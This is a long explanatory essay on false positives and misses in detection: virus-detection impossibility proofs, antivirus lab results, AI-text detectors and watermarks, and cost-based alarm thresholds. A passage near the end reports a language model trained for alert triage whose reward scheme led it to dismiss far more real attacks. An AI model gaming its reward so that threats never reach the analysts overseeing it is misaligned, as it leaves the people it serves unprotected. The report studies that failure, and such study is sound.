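Computer scientists have proved that no detector can be right about every program. This is true even though an antivirus program has far better evidence than a network monitor, which has to identify intruders from traces in the traffic. An antivirus program can read every instruction in a suspicious file and run the file repeatedly.

### A program that does the opposite

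Fred Cohen wrote his first computer virus in November 1983, for a security seminar. In five authorised attacks on a shared computer, it gained full rights over the system in under an hour each time, and once in under five minutes. He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by inserting a possibly altered copy of itself. The definition doesn't require harm, so a self-copying program that asked permission and then compressed files to save space would still count as a virus.

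Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no detector can sort all programs correctly into viruses and non-viruses, and the journal version followed three years later. The proof has five steps:

1. Suppose there is a detector that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Write a program that contains a copy of this detector and runs it on the program's own text.
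3. If the detector answers "virus", the program stops without infecting anything. It is therefore harmless, and the answer was a false positive.
4. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects other files. It is therefore a virus, and the answer was a false negative.
5. Both answers are wrong, so the detector can't exist.

A real detector could avoid both errors on this program by never answering, and the program would then wait forever and infect nothing. So every detector has some program that it misses, wrongly flags or never classifies.

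The program in the proof looks contrived because its author needs a copy of the detector. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) gives another proof that doesn't need one. It relies on Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run forever. Any program can be modified so that it writes only to a temporary copy of the files, then infects a real file when it finishes. The modified program is a virus if the original finishes and harmless if it doesn't. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. Similar arguments apply to almost any question about what a program will do, so a broader definition of malicious software wouldn't help.

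Running the program and watching it does not help either. Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) gives the example of a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by his definition, but it does this only when someone feeds it the right code. To predict its behaviour, the detector would have to judge that code by reading it, which is the original problem.

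### One virus that no detector gets right

Cohen's proof starts with a detector and builds a program to defeat it, but he thought that a defender who had caught a copy of a particular virus could always write a perfect detector for it. His example virus put 1234567 on the first line of every file it infected, so checking that line would find it. An attacker could change the line to 123456, but the defender could then check for that too. He concluded that "no infection can exist that cannot be detected".

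David Chess and Steve White showed in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) that this is false for viruses that rewrite themselves. They treated such a virus as a family of programs, each of which eventually produces all the others. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) sets out their example, which works like this:

1. Each program in the family contains a test routine and runs it on the program's own text.
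2. If the routine returns "true", the program stops. If it returns "false", the program swaps the routine for a randomly generated one and spreads.
3. Because the new routine is random, it could be any program at all, including any detector that someone has written for this family.
4. Consider the program whose routine is that detector. If the detector flags it, it stops and never spreads, so it isn't a virus. If the detector clears it, it spreads.

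This one virus defeats every detector, including those written later by people who have a copy and understand it completely. Chess and White summarized the practical effect more narrowly, saying that having a copy of a virus doesn't guarantee that anyone can write a detector for it with no false positives.

A detector that tolerates some false positives can still catch every copy by flagging every program built to this pattern, whatever its test routine contains. It would wrongly flag only programs whose routine always stops them. These are complete viruses that are permanently disabled, so few people would mind losing them.

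### What the proofs leave open

These errors occur because no single method can correctly classify every program, even though each program has a correct classification and its full text determines what it will do on a given input. Overlapping distributions are a different cause of error, and no amount of computing power can separate them.

The proofs therefore imply no minimum error rates on real files. For any finite collection of programs, a detector containing a list of the correct answers would make no errors. Somebody would still have to find those answers, and the detector would still fail on some program outside the list, but the proofs don't establish whether anybody will ever encounter that program.

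Evans points out that flagging nothing eliminates false positives and flagging everything eliminates false negatives. A more useful rule is to run a program and flag it only once it infects something. This never produces a false positive, and with unlimited time it would catch any virus that needs no outside input. But it can never rule out that a running program is a virus, because a program that has infected nothing for a million steps may infect a file on the next.

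Real computers have limited memory, which makes the problem solvable in principle. A machine with finite memory has a finite number of states, and once it returns to an earlier state it repeats itself forever. A detector could therefore find the answer by simulating a program for as many steps as the machine has states. But Evans considers a computer with only 16 kilobytes of memory and finds that its number of possible states has more than 39,000 digits, so nobody could finish the simulation. Spinellis proved that reliable detection is NP-complete for some realistic viruses, so no known method is fast in every case.

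So undecidability supports neither the evidence claim nor the absolute claim, and it doesn't even establish a tradeoff. If a detector gets one program wrong, its maker can list that program as an exception without causing errors on other existing files. Cohen's argument then shows how to construct a new program that the corrected detector misclassifies.

Cohen expected practical detectors to produce both false positives and false negatives. He suggested flagging events that are rare in normal use, but recognized that an attacker who knew the threshold could keep a virus just below it. He therefore proposed changing the threshold repeatedly, so that undetected viruses would at least have to spread slowly.

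### Asking an easier question

Evans concludes that defenders should redefine the problem. They can control what a program is able to do, which doesn't require predicting what it will do. For example, the computer could let a program write only to a temporary copy of the user's files and then delete the copy. This would protect the files from any program, but it would also stop a word processor from saving a document.

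A looser rule would allow some changes and block others. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such a monitor couldn't be perfect if someone can define malicious behaviour precisely. That is hard because the same behaviour can be welcome or unwelcome. A program that replaces the advertisements on web pages might be malware, an ad blocker, or something the user knowingly accepted in return for a free service. If malicious and harmless programs differ only in what the user wanted, the two classes again overlap in everything the monitor can observe.

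Cohen looked for ways to stop viruses without detecting them. A virus can spread widely only if users share information, if the recipients can pass it on, and if a computer can run what it receives as a program. Removing any of these conditions contains the virus, at a cost:

- A computer that receives nothing from outside can't catch a virus from outside, but its users can't benefit from anyone else's work.
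- A mail system that can only display messages can't be infected by them, but nobody could develop software on such a system.
- A system can count how many times a file has passed from one user to another and refuse it beyond some limit. Tracking exactly where information has come from takes too much computation, so a practical system has to err on the side of caution. Cohen predicted that such systems would block more and more legitimate sharing until they were close to isolation.

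The growing restriction in the last case is a rise in false positives.

Approval lists block every program that nobody has approved, which reverses the usual default. The list may hold a fingerprint of each permitted file, or the computer may accept any program with a digital signature from a trusted publisher. Signatures are much like the methyl marks on bacterial DNA and have the same weakness, because anything that gets the mark is left alone. The SolarWinds intruders exploited this by hiding their code in a genuine update.

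An approval list also resembles the list of self peptides that T cells partly memorise, but the body's proteins barely change during a lifetime, while software changes with every update. Harley argues in *Spotlight on security* that adding a wrongly flagged file to a list of safe programs is a poor remedy, because the developer's next build is a different file and may set off the same alarm. Whoever decides what to approve also faces the original detection problem, though with more time and perhaps some knowledge of who wrote the program.

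A defender can also examine each program for a limited time and then decide whether it is malicious. A virus can evade this check by waiting until the examination ends. One of Cohen's examples does no damage until a set date, then locks up the whole system. Longer examination would catch more of these viruses, but it would also delay every legitimate program.

### How current products do

Antivirus products combine several of these methods, and independent laboratories measure how often they fail. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) covered 20 consumer products in March 2026, with default settings on Windows 11. The laboratory chose 10,000 recent and common malware samples and had each product scan them offline and online. It then ran the samples that the product hadn't detected. It counted a sample as missed if the product failed to prevent or undo all the changes the sample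 made. The laboratory also scanned and ran a set of clean files to count false alarms.

| Product | Malware missed, out of 10,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| F-Secure, TotalAV (Avira engine) | 2 each | 19 each |
| Avast, AVG, Norton (Avast engine) | 3 each | 9 each |
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 |
| McAfee | 3 | 14 |
| Fortect (Avira engine) | 5 | 10 |
| Bitdefender | 6 | 4 |
| G Data (Bitdefender engine) | 6 | 5 |
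| Microsoft | 7 | 3 |
| ESET | 7 | 16 |
| Total Defense, VIPRE (Bitdefender engine) | 9 each | 4 each |
| Sophos | 41 | 19 |
| Malwarebytes | 41 | 23 |
| K7 | 41 | 24 |
| Quick Heal | 50 | 16 |
| Panda | 83 | 54 |
| Trend Micro | 91 | 8 |

Products with fewer misses did not tend to have more false alarms. If all 20 products were on one tradeoff curve and differed only in their thresholds, the rank correlation between misses and false alarms would be close to −1. It is about +0.2. Several products share an engine, the part that does most of the detection, and counting each engine once raises the correlation to roughly 0.4 or 0.5. With only 13 engines, that is weak evidence that the better detectors are better on both measures, but fairly strong evidence against a single shared curve. Kaspersky, for example, missed fewer samples than Fortect and had a fifth as many false alarms.

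Products that share an engine show signs of a tradeoff. Fortect missed three more samples than F-Secure and TotalAV but raised nine fewer false alarms. Total Defense and VIPRE missed three more than G Data and raised one fewer false alarm. The threshold claim predicts this pattern if the companies tuned a shared engine differently, though the numbers are small and each company may add its own protection. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test* (2026) notes that a high detection score is easy to get with lax rules if false positives don't matter.

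The laboratory therefore lowers the awards of products with many false alarms. Fortect received the top award, while F-Secure and TotalAV, which had fewer misses, received the one below it. The laboratory in effect judged that three extra detections in 10,000 weren't worth nine extra false alarms. Someone with irreplaceable data on their computer might prefer the extra detections.

The test also shows how much additional evidence helps. On average, the products detected 91.2% of the samples when scanning offline and 96.8% when they could also consult their companies' servers. They stopped 99.79% once they could also watch the samples run. Over the same three stages, Panda's figure rose from 56.1% to 88.2% to 99.17%. The servers can also reduce false alarms, because they hold lists of programs known to be safe. AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms may be more common offline.

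The average miss rate in ordinary use may be higher or lower than 0.21%. The laboratory drops some of the samples that every product detects, which makes the set harder to detect than malware in general. But it stopped collecting samples about a month before the test, so the companies had time to learn about them. Attackers can also change their programs until the products stop detecting them, so a rate measured in March may not hold in June.

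Still, the ranking seems reasonably stable. Seven products won the top award in another of the laboratory's tests, which ran from February to May and used threats from the web (AV-Comparatives, *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026*, 2026). Six of them had also won it in March.

J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up* reports that in a test between March and June, the best of 16 products stopped 99.8% of 400 real-world attacks, and none of the 16 raised a false alarm on common business software. Common software is the easiest kind to get right, because security companies have probably seen the files before. As in cancer screening, a malware detector's error rates depend on which harmless cases the testers include.

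### When the false positive is part of Windows

The number of files wrongly flagged as malicious doesn't measure how much harm each false alarm does. In a well-known case on 21 April 2010, McAfee sent its customers an update that made its antivirus software flag svchost.exe as a virus on many computers running Windows XP. Windows uses that file to run many of its background services, so when the software removed or blocked it, computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. McAfee soon withdrew the update, but computers without a network connection couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

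If a company tests an update on 100,000 clean files and the update wrongly flags one, its false-positive rate is 0.001%, better than most detectors in any field. If the flagged file belongs to a rare game, the error affects few people. If it is a part of Windows on a million customers' computers, the error occurs a million times almost at once, because the update reaches everyone. The errors are perfectly correlated, so the large number of computers gives no protection. Harley describes false positives as unintended attacks on availability, meaning people's ability to use their own systems, and says that no responsible company can promise its customers will never suffer a serious one.

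False positives are hard to avoid because malware authors alter their code with each new copy and no antivirus company has the staff to inspect every sample. Each detection rule therefore has to be general enough to catch many variants, and it can then cover innocent programs too. AV-Comparatives built harmless installation programs from official open-source projects, and several products flagged them, apparently because malware often uses the same packaging. In the early days of viruses that spread through macros (small programs inside Word documents), at least one company in effect followed Evans's trivial rule of flagging everything. It "cleaned" every document by disabling its macros and announced that it had solved the problem.

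Antivirus companies also copy one another's mistakes. Kaspersky once created harmless files, deliberately flagged some of them as malicious, and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service that shows which antivirus products flag a file. Within ten days, 14 other companies were flagging the same files. Agreement among several products is therefore weaker evidence that a file is malicious than it would be if each product judged the file independently.

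Users, like security analysts, can lose faith in alarms, and Harley notes that they may then tell their antivirus product to allow a malicious file. Some makers of little-used programs report that antivirus companies decline to fix a false positive because too few people use the program to justify the work, so the errors that last longest tend to affect rare software.

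## Detecting text written by AI

AI-written text is hard to detect because its distribution overlaps with that of human-written text, not because the problem is undecidable. In 2023, researchers argued over whether this overlap would make detection impossible. A false positive, in which a human text is flagged as AI-written, can lead to a wrongful accusation of cheating.

### The argument that detection must fail

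Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, measured detectors by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If TV is the total variation distance between human and machine text, then for any detector:

area under the ROC curve ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

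The two error rates add up to at least 1 − TV, so sensitivity can exceed the false-positive rate by at most TV. The highest possible ROC curve therefore stays TV above the diagonal until it reaches 100% sensitivity. The formula gives the area under that curve.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the upper limit on a detector's AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Even the best detector would then rate a random human text as more likely to be AI-written than a random AI text about a third of the time. Catching 90% of AI essays while flagging 1% of human ones would require a TV of at least 0.89.

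Sadasivan and colleagues then reasoned that as language models imitate people more closely, the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text should shrink and detection should become steadily harder. They called the result a "fundamental tradeoff" between false positives and false negatives. The theorem doesn't establish that TV is shrinking, and they acknowledged that this is very hard to measure because nobody can estimate a distribution over all possible texts from a finite sample.

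They first used artificial data, where they could calculate the distance exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the source they were imitating. For real text, they compared a collection of web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. The estimated distance was smaller for larger models.

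The second test is weak evidence. Replacing each word with one of five groups discards most of the difference between the two kinds of text, so the measured distance is only a lower limit on the real one and can fall even when the real distance doesn't.

### The reply

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the bound but disputed the conclusion. They argued that a detector with enough text can tell human and machine writing apart unless the two have exactly the same distribution. Each sentence can serve as an independent reading, and errors fall as readings are added. The number of sentences needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is now the distance between the distributions of single human and machine sentences.

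Suppose some habit of style appears in 60% of a model's sentences and 40% of human sentences, and that sentences are independent. The total variation distance (TV) between model and human text is then 0.2 for a single sentence. The detector counts the sentences with the habit and flags the text if the count is high enough.

| Sentences in the text | Each error, with the threshold at half the sentences | AI texts missed when false positives are 1% | TV for the whole text | Limit on the area under the curve |
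|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 98.5% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 25 | 15% | 63% | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2% | 4% | 0.96 | 0.999 |

The last column uses the formula of Sadasivan and colleagues. Their theorem applies to text of any length, and the distance between human and AI writing is much larger for whole texts than for single sentences. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised the area under its ROC curve from 73% to 97%. They estimated a similar gain for the best possible detector when it used six-word sequences instead of single words, but this is probably an overestimate because they had only 500 passages from each source. Most six-word sequences would occur only once in a sample that small, which makes any two samples look different.

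Sentences in real text aren't independent, so Chakraborty and colleagues extended their proof to cover sentences on the same topic, where detection requires more text. An author's personal style is a harder problem. Someone who has the habit in 60% of their sentences looks like the model however much they write, so a detector would need some other difference to avoid flagging them.

### Length, convergence and editing

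Whether detection works depends partly on how much text there is. Chakraborty and colleagues considered cases such as a social media account, which may contain hundreds of posts, but a teacher usually has one essay. With 25 sentences, or about 500 words, the detector in the example misses most AI texts if it can wrongly flag at most 1% of human ones. Real detectors can do much better at the same length because they use many features at once.

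It also depends on how quickly machine text converges on human text. So far, detectors have improved faster than models have converged. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 72 general-purpose language models could tell if a person or an AI had written each of 860 documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the prose with 55% accuracy. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. The older models must have been missing evidence in the text.

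Models from different AI companies even differ detectably from one another. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. This would be impossible if those models had all converged on human writing.

There are some signs that AI text is converging with human writing. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) reports that a set of language models acting as detectors averaged 80% accuracy on text from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, and 73% on text from the newer Claude Opus 4.7. *LLMTrace* (2025) found no such trend, but its detectors were trained on more text from recent models. Chakraborty and colleagues doubted that models would ever match human writing exactly, because people write in varied ways.

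The third factor is whether people edit the machine's text or use the machine to edit their own. If editing in the example reduced the habit from 60% to 50% of sentences, TV would halve and the detector would need about four times as many sentences.

### How detectors perform now

The best detectors now have very low error rates on text written entirely by a person or entirely by an AI. Desai and colleagues tested ten models on about 36,000 documents from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts known to be written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. With a sample of that size, Pangram's true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

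In independent tests of earlier versions, the leading detectors rarely flagged human text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages and AI passages of matching length and subject. In each of six genres, Pangram flagged fewer than 1% of the human passages and missed at most 2% of the AI passages from any model. RoBERTa, an open detector trained on GPT-2's output, flagged 31% to 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

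These figures are somewhat favourable to the detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's best threshold for each genre using the same passages that produced the figures. On a scale from 0 to 1, Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, so a user with a single threshold for all genres could do worse. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) reports that one shared threshold gives very different false-positive rates for different kinds of text, and recommends against basing decisions about individuals on a short-text detector alone.

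In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages were written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Three AI models wrote the rest, some in response to a simple request and others in imitation of a particular author.

| Detector | Human passages flagged, out of 495 | AI passages missed, simple request, out of 297 | AI passages missed, imitating an author, out of 297 |
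|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 |

Imitation should bring the two distributions closer together, and all three detectors missed more AI text, as we would expect from the bound. They did worst on scientific writing, where they missed 24% to 29% of the imitations. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%.

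Detection is also weaker outside English. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught 71% of AI texts in other languages. In the same study, Pangram 4 raised two false alarms on 20,100 web pages from an earlier control period, while an open detector raised 1,593 on the same pages. People's impression of how often detectors raise false alarms therefore depends heavily on which detector they have tried.

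The best evidence from real use comes from Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran GPTZero and Pangram on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme, each with about five essays. Essays submitted before ChatGPT's release could be treated as human-written. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of those earlier applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%.

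Isley and colleagues counted only GPTZero's high-confidence "AI" verdicts as positives. Counting "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts as well raised its false-positive rate per essay about tenfold. This illustrates the threshold claim, and the strict setting presumably misses some applicants who used AI only in part.

The base rate is also far more favourable than in network security. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants. If its false-positive rate was still about 0.8%, at most one in 70 of those applicants was wrongly flagged. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, almost all the alarms from a detector this accurate would have been false.

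### People writing in a second language

Much of the concern about false positives dates from 2023. In a study that year by Liang and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), seven detectors wrongly flagged a large share of English-test essays by Chinese students but rarely flagged native speakers' writing. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the Chinese students' essays. Many detectors of the time looked for predictable wording, which is common both in AI text and in the writing of people with a smaller vocabulary. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that it found a significant gap between the two groups only in texts under 300 words. The paper also reports concern that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, though the evidence is anecdotal.

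Current commercial detectors seem to have largely fixed the problem of higher false-positive rates for non-native English writers. Isley and colleagues found no higher rate among international applicants or among those who had taken an English test. But only 1,580 applicants reported test scores over the six years. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, a false-positive rate of 0.8% would mean about six false alarms, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Applicants to a selective programme also probably write better English than most learners.

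Some open detectors still produce many false positives. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Four detectors that relied on simple measures of how predictable the words were flagged more than 99% of the manuscripts.

Predictable wording is weak evidence that AI wrote a manuscript, because academic prose is predictable whoever writes it. Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, flagged almost none of the manuscripts in a test by Park and colleagues. But this test included only human manuscripts, so the low figure doesn't show how much AI text Binoculars would catch.

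They also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a professional editor. Editing raised the false-positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32% and lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The author was the same in both versions, so these detectors were responding to style as well as to who wrote the text.

### Text that a person and a machine wrote together

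Low error rates on purely human or purely AI text don't carry over to mixed text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test on research abstracts. Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that an AI had lightly refined. GPTZero flagged 38% to 49% of the refined abstracts.

Flagging human text that AI has edited is a false positive if the detector is meant to enforce a rule that allows help with grammar and wording, but it is correct if the rule forbids any use of AI. The public datasets that Desai and colleagues used label any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram applies the label only above a certain amount of editing, and better detectors can't settle this disagreement about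 what the label means. Claude Fable 5.2 agreed with the datasets on 81% of the edited documents, compared with 96% or more on the other kinds.

### Watermarks

A company that runs a language model can make the model's text easier to detect. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often has several suitable candidates. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a scheme in 2023 that uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and makes the model favour green tokens. Anyone with the key can then count the green tokens in a text.

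Suppose a watermark labels half the vocabulary green at each step and raises the share of green tokens from about 50%, as in human text, to 70%. A human writer would reach 70% by chance a little less than 1% of the time in a text of 40 tokens, and less than once in 100 billion texts of 300 tokens. Sadasivan and colleagues report that this scheme caught 99.8% of watermarked passages of about 300 tokens with a false-positive rate of 1%.

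The key also makes false positives easier to control. Their rate follows from how the key divides the vocabulary, so nobody has to estimate it from samples of human writing, and people writing in a second language should be no more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. *TextSeal* (2026) favors a statistical test of this kind over a trained classifier because a false positive can be a wrongful accusation and a classifier has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

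Favouring green tokens sometimes makes the model choose a worse word. *DMark* (2025) reports this for diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. A weak watermark preserved text quality, while a strong one gave perfect detection but significantly worse text.

SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, has a version designed to avoid lowering the quality of the text. It uses a secret key to choose among words the model was already likely to use, so that the choices look normal to anyone without the key. With the key as extra evidence, a detector can catch more AI text at the same false positive rate than one that reads only the text. According to *Watermarking* (2026), a study of about 20 million responses from Google's Gemini found no significant drop in users' feedback.

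But the signal is weaker. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) tested this version with false positives at 1%. The detector caught 39% of watermarked texts at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On computer code it did little better than chance, because code often leaves the model little choice about the next token. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) describes another version of SynthID-Text that gives up some quality for a stronger signal. The owner can reduce both errors together by accepting that loss of quality, just as the bacterium can by making more of both its enzymes.

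Bacteria mark their own DNA, so any DNA without the mark is suspect, but a watermark marks AI-generated text, so text without one may come from a person or from a model whose developer didn't add it. Rewording also weakens watermarks, as it does other detectors.

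## Ways of managing the two errors

The owner of a language model can make its text easier to detect by adding a watermark. Defenders who can't improve their evidence so easily can still choose which error to make more often.

### Setting the threshold by cost

An alarm does harm if the item is harmless, and silence does harm if it is a threat. A detector causes the least harm on average if it raises an alarm whenever the chance of a threat, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the chance that the item is harmless, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' rule turns this into a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

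alarm if likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm × share harmless) / (cost of a miss × share of threats)

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and 1% of items are threats. The right-hand side is then 0.99/10, or about 0.1. The detector should raise an alarm even when the evidence favours "harmless" by ten to one, because a 1 in 1,000 chance that the item is a threat is enough to justify an alarm.

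The table applies this rule to the earlier example of two normal distributions with averages two standard deviations apart. It covers 10,000 items, 100 of them threats, and measures harm in units of the harm from one false alarm.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold midway between the averages | 1,571 | 16 | 17,400 |
| Flag everything | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Cost-based threshold, one reading | 5,560 | 1.6 | 7,100 |
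| Cost-based threshold, nine independent readings | 44 | 0.04 | 80 |

With one reading, the best available rule flags more than half of the harmless items, and only 2% of its alarms are correct. Better evidence reduces the harm far more than a better threshold does.

A low base rate raises the threshold. At Axelsson's hypothetical site, where 2 events in 100,000 were intrusions, the same costs give a threshold of 50, so an alarm is worthwhile only if the evidence is at least 50 times as likely under an intrusion as under normal activity.

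### Smoke detectors and biased minds

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses the same reasoning in *The smoke detector principle* (2018) to explain why the body's defences so often seem excessive. His example is an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of such responses will be false alarms and still normal. The 99% figure is right only for noises at the threshold, because many noises that make an animal flee will come with a higher chance of a lion.

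Nesse applies the principle to anxiety, cough, fever and vomiting. It explains why doctors can often suppress these responses safely, and why doing so is occasionally disastrous, as when a patient develops pneumonia after surgery because a drug stopped the coughing.

Error management theory, which Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000, extends the argument to beliefs. Their original case, which *The Relationship Between Men’s Self-Perceived Attractiveness and Ratings of Women’s Sexual Intent* summarises, is that men tend to see sexual interest in women who are only being friendly. According to the theory, men do this because missing a willing partner was worse for them in the past than making a mistaken approach.

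Unequal error costs can justify a biased choice without any bias in belief. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, illustrate this with a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability 1% and otherwise loses $1. Someone who knows the odds and takes the gamble makes a good choice, even though they will almost always lose. Likewise, a walker who steps carefully around a stick may know that it is probably a stick. In their model, unequal error costs strongly affected choices, while a bias in perception sent beliefs in the wrong direction only if it was strong. In their experiment, a prompt meant to make people more inclined to see a hidden agent had no detectable effect on choices. A high rate of false alarms is therefore poor evidence that a mind, or an immune system, perceives the world wrongly.

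Frequent false alarms don't show that a defence is well designed, because some ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm would justify almost any rate of them. Nesse's principle therefore explains a particular defence only if someone measures those harms independently. Nesse also limits the principle to cases where responding does little harm.

### When the response itself can kill

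An immune attack is often not cheap. Metcalf and Graham (2018), in *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences*, modelled an animal that can die from an infection it fails to detect, from an immune attack launched without an infection, or from the damage of fighting a real one. They assumed an ROC curve on which sensitivity is 1 − e^(−γF), where F is the false-positive rate and γ measures how different pathogens look from the host. The false-positive rate that maximises survival is:

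F = (1/γ) × ln(γ × i × D / ((1 − i) × A))

Here, i is the share of animals infected, A is the risk of death from a false alarm, and D is the increase in the risk of death when an infection is missed rather than detected. This is the same cost-based threshold, with deaths as the costs.

With γ = 4, a value they use, and A equal to D, the best false-positive rate is 35% when half of the animals are infected, which gives a sensitivity of 75%. When 30% are infected, the best false-positive rate is 13%, which gives a sensitivity of 42%. When fewer than 20% are infected, an animal does best by never responding.

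Metcalf and Graham then let the strength of the response vary too, with stronger responses controlling infections better but doing more damage. Survival peaked both when hosts detected pathogens readily and responded mildly and when they detected them rarely and responded hard. Metcalf and Graham used these two peaks to explain why female birds and mammals often detect pathogens more readily while males kill infected cells more aggressively. The immune tradeoffs alone predicted the reverse, and the model matched the observed pattern only after they added extra risks of infection or death during the years of raising young. Their explanation of the sex difference is therefore more speculative than the two peaks.

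Security teams can similarly set a low threshold for a program that only slows down suspicious software, but they need a high one for a program that shuts a server down. In *Testing* (2014), the security researcher Dan Geer gives examples of both. Rebuilding a virtual machine from a clean copy takes little effort, so any doubt about the machine is reason enough to do it. Rushing out an emergency software update just to correct a spelling mistake is not worth the disruption.

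### Costs that change or go unnoticed

The formula requires a value for the harm from each error, and the harm from a false alarm may depend on how many others there are. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated the computer logs of a very large technology company and assumed that the company's analysts could handle ten false alarms a day. When the simulated company grew tenfold, the share of attacks that one detection system found within this limit fell from 62% to 32%, because there was more harmless activity that could set off false alarms.

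A designer can also set the relative weight of the two errors by accident. Canale trained a small language model to sort alerts, giving it one point for dismissing a false alarm and half a point for sending an attack to an analyst. It lost one point for dismissing an attack and earned nothing for sending on a false alarm. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, dismissing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earns p/2. Dismissing therefore earns more whenever p is below 40%, as if a miss were only one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Before training, the model dismissed 36% of attacks of kinds it had not seen. After each of the six training runs, it dismissed between 43% and 86%. Canale thinks this incentive is the likely cause but couldn't test it directly.

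### Adding a second test

A second test can remove most false alarms at a small cost in misses. Suppose 100 items in a million are threats:

1. The first test has a sensitivity of 99% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 99 threats and about 50,000 harmless items.
2. The second test examines only the flagged items, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It confirms 94 of the threats and about 500 of the harmless items.

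Precision rises from 0.2% to 16%, and five more threats go undetected. These figures assume that the two tests' errors are independent. If the second test tends to make the same mistakes as the first, and so wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless items instead of 1%, there are 5,000 false alarms.

Geer, who compares security testing with medical screening, also considers cost. In his example, 1% of a million items are what the tester is looking for. One test costs 30 cents, has a sensitivity of 99.99% and wrongly flags 10% of harmless items. Another costs $30, has a sensitivity of 90% and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless items.

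| Tests | Misses | False alarms | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap only | 1 | 99,000 | $0.3 million |
| Expensive only | 1,000 | 99 | $30 million |
| Cheap, then expensive | 1,001 | 10 | $3.6 million |
| Expensive, then cheap | 1,001 | 10 | $30 million |

The order of the tests changes how much testing costs but not the errors. Adding the expensive test to the cheap one removes about 99,000 false alarms but adds 1,000 misses, so it makes sense only if a miss is less than about 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Adding the expensive test makes less sense when threats are common. If 70% of the items were threats, the cheap test alone would make about 30,000 errors, and adding the expensive one would raise this to about 70,000.

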